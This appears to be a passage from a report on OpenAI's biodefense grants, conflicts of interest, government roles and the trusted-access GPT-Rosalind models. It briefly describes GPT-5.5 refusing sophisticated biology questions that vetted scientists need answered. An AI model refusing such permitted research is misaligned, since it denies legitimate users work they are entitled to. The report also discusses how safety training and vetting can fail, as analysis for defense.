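Most of the grant money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs the OpenAI company. Zaremba's essay *Resilience in the age of AI* reports that in June 2026 the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The grants cover biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba did not say how much of the money was for biodefense. In September 2026, the foundation's home page still listed his essay as the latest news on the program.

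OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba wrote that the company's early team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He now considers that only one part of the work. In biology, the OpenAI Foundation prioritizes measures that work against any pathogen, because AI could help people create many different threats. Its examples include better detection, protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures.

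The Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio Detection fits this description closely. SecureBio Detection is a division of SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tests OpenAI's models. It looks for outbreaks through metagenomic sequencing of wastewater and nasal swabs, reading all the genetic material in a sample without choosing in advance which organisms to look for. A conventional test looks for pathogens on a list, and SecureBio points out that someone could engineer a pathogen that matches nothing on it.

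SecureBio currently needs 14 days to get from collecting a sample to a result that officials can act on. It plans to cut this to three days within a year. Suppose infections double every three days and officials respond as soon as they have a result. With the 14-day process, they would face about 13 times as many infections when they respond as with the three-day process (2^(11/3) ≈ 12.7), or about 3.6 times as many if infections doubled every six days.

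The actual gain could be smaller, because faster processing shortens only one part of the delay. A new pathogen may spread for weeks before a sample contains enough of it to detect, and officials may hesitate to act on the result. Other parts of the grant address the first problem. SecureBio will extend its nasal swab program to three more cities and increase its sequencing to an average of 80 billion pairs of short genetic sequences a week, which makes it more likely to detect a rare pathogen.

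SecureBio expects to get most of the planned speedup from moving samples faster, automating their preparation and running more computers at once, none of which needs new science. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has been running well below that because of the cost of supplies. This is a good case for a grant, since the main obstacle is money. SecureBio will also hire outsiders to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit. It acknowledges that protecting a whole country would take significantly more money and effort, and hopes to show government and philanthropic funders what such a system would cost.

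OpenAI the company runs a separate, much smaller grant program. In August 2026, it chose 14 organizations from more than 400 applicants and committed $1 million to them in total, an average of about $71,000 each. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reported that each could also receive up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The credits could therefore total up to $14 million, 14 times the cash.

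One of the 14 was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes. It will study how AI developers and biosecurity experts can share information about AI-related biological risks across borders and between laboratories. Countries have different laws on using AI to design organisms, so experts are often unsure what they may tell each other. Hayley Severance of NTI said the project would look for barriers to sharing and ways to overcome them. The project is useful groundwork, but NTI would still need governments and companies to share the information.

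### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI profits from the technology whose risks these groups are trying to reduce. So does its Foundation, which owns roughly a quarter of the company and has nearly the same directors. A company whose products add to a risk should arguably help pay for protection against it. But OpenAI and its Foundation also decide who gets the money, which is a problem because few organizations have the expertise to judge OpenAI's models.

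SecureBio is the clearest example, since one division takes the Foundation's money while another reports on OpenAI's safeguards. SecureBio replies that its AI team has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables, and that the grant can fund only detection. The grant does not limit what anyone at SecureBio can research, publish or say, and SecureBio says it told the Foundation that the money would not influence its views on any company's models.

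These rules protect well against direct pressure, but less well against staff gradually softening their findings because they know their colleagues hope for another grant. SecureBio's published work is somewhat reassuring, although outsiders can't see what it leaves out. Its report on OpenAI's current flagship model disclosed the training fault involving synthesis screening, even though this was unflattering to OpenAI.

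SecureBio has other ties to the industry besides the grant. It relies on OpenAI for early access to unreleased models, and developers commonly pay for evaluations of this kind. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* also lists SecureBio among those receiving money to test AI agents. OpenAI is a member of the Forum, an industry body. Payment for evaluations is arguably a bigger concern than the detection grant, because it goes to the people doing the tests rather than to a separate division.

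People at OpenAI have more direct personal interests in Red Queen Bio. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Nicole Seligman, a board member, had both invested in Helix Nano, so they were due to receive shares in the new company. Kwon had an indirect stake worth less than $2,500. Seetharaman reported that, according to OpenAI, none of the three took part in approving the investment, and its chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict reviewed and approved it.

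That dealt with the vote, but not with Red Queen Bio's role in testing OpenAI's models. Helix Nano had helped OpenAI create tests of its models' biological risks, and Red Queen Bio helped run the GPT-5 experiment about a month after OpenAI's investment. Red Queen Bio's chief executive, Nikolai Eroshenko, co-wrote OpenAI's account of it. The company therefore helps measure the abilities of a model made by one of its owners, and it has a commercial interest in people taking AI-enabled threats seriously. An independent laboratory could repeat the experiment, which would be a better check than any internal rule.

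NTI's position is milder. Teran, its consultant, praised OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent about a year before the grant, so the grant doesn't explain the praise. Readers would have more reason to discount similar praise made since the grant.

Few named critics appear to have written about these grants directly. But Panjabi's objection to voluntary safeguards also applies to them, since a company that can decide how much to spend on outside defenses can also decide to stop. OpenAI could also use the grants to deflect criticism that it doesn't do enough about its own models. They would be a poor answer to that criticism, because a faster warning does not prevent an attack or treat anyone who falls ill.

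### Which defenses need governments

In August 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a US biodefense plan led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the White House homeland security adviser from 2021 to 2025. *Deterrence by Resilience* argues that the country should be so well prepared that adversaries doubt a biological attack would work. This argument is close to McMahon's reasoning at Valthos, but the plan covers far more than any startup could build.

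Sherwood-Randall sees this as work for the private sector as well as governments. In an interview with Goldsmith, *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, she described the sector as a source of innovation and of some of the risk, but also of defense. Private money suits early work that might fail, such as designing an antibody or showing that three-day detection is possible. Her proposals suggest that it is much less able to turn that work into permanent national protection.

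In detection, for example, SecureBio's grant pays for about a year of improvements, while Sherwood-Randall wants a nationwide system with legal requirements for coverage and speed. She proposes a trust fund with money guaranteed over several years, automatic extra funding in an emergency, and matching grants for state and local governments. A foundation could pay for some of this, but it could not require every state to take part, and a warning system offers little security if it would close when a donor lost interest.

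Synthesis screening needs the force of law for a different reason. If screening is voluntary, an attacker can look for a DNA maker that doesn't do it. Grants can improve screening software, but they can't force a reluctant company to use it. Sherwood-Randall would require makers to check orders and customers, and would extend customer checks to buyers of benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA.

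Governments also have information and powers that companies lack. Investigators may need intelligence and police records as well as genetic evidence to work out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. Sherwood-Randall also proposes a national authority to speed up clinical trials in an emergency, which would help companies such as Red Queen Bio with the stage that AI speeds up least.

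Her proposals include a reserve of biotechnology companies that would provide computing power, drug development and manufacturing in a crisis. She modeled it on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which US airlines commit aircraft to the military for emergencies. She also proposes a public-private National Institute for Bioresilience, with its own computing power and data, to study threats and speed up countermeasures.

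OpenAI accepts much of this division of labor. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan it published in June, states that the company does not see biodefense as "a technology problem alone", which is more cautious than Kwon's remark. OpenAI wants governments to fund testing facilities, modernize how they buy new tools, and support manufacturing, including extra capacity for emergencies.

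OpenAI's list of what governments can do omits binding rules for AI developers. Sherwood-Randall would require biosecurity tests before the release of high-risk AI systems, monitoring for misuse afterward, and reports of incidents. She consulted large AI companies for her report and told Goldsmith that they want such guidelines so that they know the limits they can work within.

She also said that the program would need new legislation. Goldsmith, who interviewed her, doubted that Congress would act without strong pressure from a president, and did not expect that pressure from the current administration. She agreed that the obstacles were serious. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) had called in July for US investment in many of the same areas, including disease surveillance, countermeasures and tracing the source of an attack.

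Britain has gone further toward a joint institution. On October 24, 2026, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will try to find new threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million, but only the government's £100 million is new funding, and the rest is in-kind support. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, along with access to models through its program for biodefense groups. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

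Scientists can use credits to help analyze data or design a vaccine, but not to pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they encourage the lab to build its work around the donors' models. The announcement didn't specify a director, site or start date, or how many years the government's £100 million has to last.

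## GPT-Rosalind and access for vetted biodefense users

OpenAI combines restrictions with support for biodefense in GPT-Rosalind, a family of AI models for life-science research that it offers only to vetted organizations. Approved scientists can get fuller answers than the public, and OpenAI relies more on knowing who they are than on blocking individual answers.

### What the model does

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first version of GPT‑Rosalind on April 16. The model, which OpenAI named after the DNA researcher Rosalind Franklin, helps scientists review literature, form hypotheses, plan experiments and analyze biological data. Early customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna.

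OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies with AI, tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences. The model had to predict how sequences would function and write new ones. Compared with 57 earlier scores from human experts, the best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on writing. Counting only the best attempt probably overstates the model's usefulness, because a scientist with a new problem may not know which attempt is best until after an experiment.

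In June, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, built from its general model GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the new model scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory problems, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The gains were smaller in medicinal chemistry (27.5% against 25.1%) and genomics (21.6% against 20.4%).

The two models probably differ more in which questions they will answer. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the new model, unlike GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The main benefit of access may be the time approved scientists save by avoiding refusals, which the test scores don't measure.

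OpenAI did not train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology, and the model scored below GPT-5.5 on a test of virology troubleshooting. This makes it a little less dangerous, but also less useful for biodefense, since many biological threats are viruses. In a DNA design test, OpenAI set an 80% win rate over Ledidi, a simple free program, as the mark of significant design ability, and the model fell well short of it. OpenAI still classified the model as High in biology, one level below Critical in its framework, which covers helping experts develop highly dangerous new threats.

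### Who can use it, and under what controls

An applicant must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own safety oversight, and keep the model in a secure system that only approved staff can access. OpenAI also checks that applicants outside government are genuine businesses and screens them for compliance problems.

Approved organizations must give access only to people who need it, remove it when the need ends, and guard against misuse by their staff. OpenAI monitors for signs of weapons work, unauthorized users and activity that doesn't fit the approved purpose. It can then ask for an explanation, narrow the organization's access or revoke it.

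OpenAI has since divided access into two tiers, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as analyzing data and planning experiments, and uses the 5.5 model under stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for more advanced biology and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organization with Discovery access needs a further review to move to the Research tier. A separate program lets vetted organizations use OpenAI's general models for biology.

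OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30, covers the newer model and has its own section on safeguards, so some of the June rules may not apply to that model. The risk tests in the addendum include one on how coronaviruses enter cells, which is closer to virology than the design tests OpenAI used in June.

### Rosalind Biodefense

On May 29, 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a program that sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for developers of defensive tools and helps them launch. OpenAI also extended access to selected US government agencies and allied partners working on public health or biodefense.

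OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program invites applications from universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups, and small and midsized companies. Those accepted can use the model for free through OpenAI's API and connect it to their own software. Applicants must explain how they will prevent misuse, and OpenAI favors projects that share their results widely. Wide sharing suits a model of how outbreaks spread better than a screening tool, because an attacker could study a published tool for gaps.

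Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, works on synthesis screening. A basic screening program compares each DNA order with a list of known dangerous sequences, so it can miss a newly designed sequence that does the same harm. Fourth Eon tries to predict what the ordered sequence would do. It planned to test GPT-Rosalind in a system that analyzes orders and writes detailed threat assessments for the companies that handle the orders.

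Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center, uses supercomputer simulations to design possible medical countermeasures, then tests them in the lab. Its scientists were examining whether AI could help them interpret complex data, choose better candidates, and use experimental results to improve the next design.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to build GPT-Rosalind into its system for engineering proteins. The laboratory wanted to screen altered enzymes faster, both to develop treatments and to understand new biological threats. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and even a small one has far more possible variants than a laboratory could make and test.

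OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organization that funds vaccine development. CEPI wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, and was also working on the Ebola outbreak under way in May. AI could shorten the early research, but scientists designed some COVID-19 vaccines within days and then spent most of a year testing and preparing to manufacture them.

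These were all plans or early work. The announcement reported no improvement in screening accuracy, no new drug candidate and no faster vaccine. For Fourth Eon, convincing evidence would compare the share of dangerous orders it catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags with and without GPT-Rosalind.

Other OpenAI projects have produced measured laboratory results. Research & Development World reported that an automated laboratory run by GPT-5 and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by about 40%. That figure reflects the whole setup, including the robots and human help with samples. Like the GPT-5 experiment with Red Queen Bio, this result shows that OpenAI's models can contribute to laboratory work, but not that GPT-Rosalind has improved biodefense.

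OpenAI's general terms for GPT-Rosalind may make it harder to turn these projects into working tools. The terms allow only internal use and rule out products for outside customers. A screening company would seem to need an exception to run its clients' DNA orders through the model, and OpenAI's application page for the biodefense program doesn't mention one.

Government users also need staff and equipment to act on the model's output, and a better model could not replace a hospital's ability to treat patients in an outbreak. Research & Development World reported that a US budget request would cut $356 million from the health department's preparedness agency and end its Hospital Preparedness Program, while sparing countermeasure work and the national stockpile.

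### The June 2026 action plan

On June 4, OpenAI published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, which presents GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense as the start of a broader strategy. The plan contains five actions:

- giving trusted defenders access to advanced models
- speeding up work on medical countermeasures
- building early warning systems
- strengthening diagnostics, preparedness and response
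- measuring the effects of AI on both risk and resilience

Like its Foundation, OpenAI is interested in more than drugs and vaccines, and wants AI to help develop better respirators and clean-air technology. It also proposes using practice exercises to test whether AI tools make officials better prepared.

The plan bars users from using the model to design, plan, improve, carry out or troubleshoot dangerous gain-of-function research, such as making a virus spread more easily between people. OpenAI takes its definition of this research from a US executive order, or any US framework that replaces it, so a change in US policy could alter what scientists in other countries may do with GPT-Rosalind.

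Some defensive research is close to the work this exclusion prohibits. For example, scientists who want to know whether a virus could escape a new antibody may have to study the changes that would let it do so. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon, but a scientist doing prohibited research may have no malicious purpose. Enforcing the exclusion therefore probably depends on monitoring and on the scientist's institution.

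OpenAI also argues that preparedness and progress are "not opposing goals", because testing and access controls give it the confidence to release capable models to the right people. GPT-Rosalind partly supports this claim, since without vetting, OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for releasing a model that refuses less. But the two goals conflict in individual decisions, because stricter checks delay or exclude some defenders and looser checks make misuse easier.

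The plan has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets. OpenAI wrote that its work should be judged by whether institutions become stronger, warnings come earlier and countermeasures become more effective. It would be hard to show that the plan had failed without a baseline or target for any of these. SecureBio's one-year target for faster detection is much easier to check. Deadlines would be especially useful because OpenAI wants defensive tools to be ready before less responsible people can use similar AI for harm.

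### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

OpenAI's largest publicly announced commitment through Rosalind Biodefense is £100 million in computing power and credits for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside £100 million from the government. The lab will also get access to OpenAI's most capable relevant models.

The Cabinet Office named two partners besides OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and may provide access to its models, and the British company Basecamp Research will share AI models built for biology. With several suppliers, the lab could compare models on the same task and would depend less on OpenAI.

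The lab will work with the agencies responsible for public health, animal health and defense research, which would have to act on its findings. It will also help Britain's medicines regulator prepare for health emergencies and decide how to regulate drugs designed by AI. Helping the regulator may be as valuable as faster drug design, because a new treatment can't reach patients until a regulator allows it. Stan reported that the lab is part of a government AI security package worth more than £600 million, including £120 million for the AI Security Institute.

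OpenAI's contribution could pay for a large amount of AI work. *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (BioTender, 2026) reported in October that GPT-Rosalind cost $25 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, $100 million, less than OpenAI pledged, would buy 4 trillion tokens. The lab is more likely to run short of scientists and laboratory time to test the model's ideas.

### Weaknesses of trusted access

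OpenAI could approve the wrong organization. It can check that an institute exists and does real research, but a government could use a real institute as cover. The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons program through Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organization. To address this risk, OpenAI keeps monitoring customers after it approves them. Its June system card has no figures on how many applicants OpenAI had rejected or how often it had revoked access, so the card doesn't show how well the vetting works.

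A trustworthy organization can also employ someone dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before trial. OpenAI requires customers to limit access and manage insider risk. These requirements should help against a careless employee or an outsider who borrows an account, but much less against an expert whose approved project already involves dangerous pathogens. OpenAI says it considers the apparent purpose of unusual activity, but such an expert's harmful work could look much like the approved work.

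OpenAI's restrictions on the public are aimed mainly at novices, but GPT-Rosalind's users are mostly trained scientists, and many already have laboratories. They are best able to act on a dangerous answer, although they need the model's help least. There are far fewer of them than ChatGPT users, and their employers know who they are, so the overall risk may still be lower than if OpenAI gave everyone the same answers.

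Mistakes in vetting are more serious with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 because OpenAI did not use the automated monitors that block unsafe responses in real time in its general products. Classifiers could still flag a conversation for review, but by then the user would have the answer, and revoking access would not take it back. When a user made a request, the main protection was the model's training to refuse help with weapons.

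Such training can fail, as SecureBio found when it tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off, though OpenAI fixed that fault before release. OpenAI responds that trusted access is GPT-Rosalind's primary safeguard, and its internal safety advisers judged the controls as a whole sufficient. Relying mainly on trusted access is reasonable for research that needs detailed answers about pathogens, but it protects less well against account theft. A thief would have an approved scientist's access, whereas a filter on responses would still apply. OpenAI could reduce this risk by keeping real-time blocking for a narrow set of requests that no approved project needs.

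Strict vetting has the opposite problem of keeping out people who would use the model well. A small laboratory may do excellent work without a compliance department or advanced security. At launch, only large customers in the United States could apply. OpenAI has since answered much of this criticism. In June, it opened applications to eligible organizations worldwide and offered an OpenAI-managed workspace to those without an Enterprise account. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for university laboratories.

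The academic offer covers only US universities and doesn't include the API. A university laboratory elsewhere needs a business agreement with OpenAI or a place in the biodefense program, which accepts applicants from any country. OpenAI says the program gets too many applications to give rejected applicants detailed feedback, though they can revise their proposals and reapply. A laboratory with good science but weak security may therefore never learn what it needs to fix.

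Government access is even narrower, since OpenAI offers it to the United States and selected allies. Outbreaks often start in countries outside that group, whose health agencies may be the first to need help. CEPI's access may benefit some of these countries indirectly, and government-affiliated teams can apply to the biodefense program. But OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcements how a health ministry outside the allied group could get direct access during an emergency.
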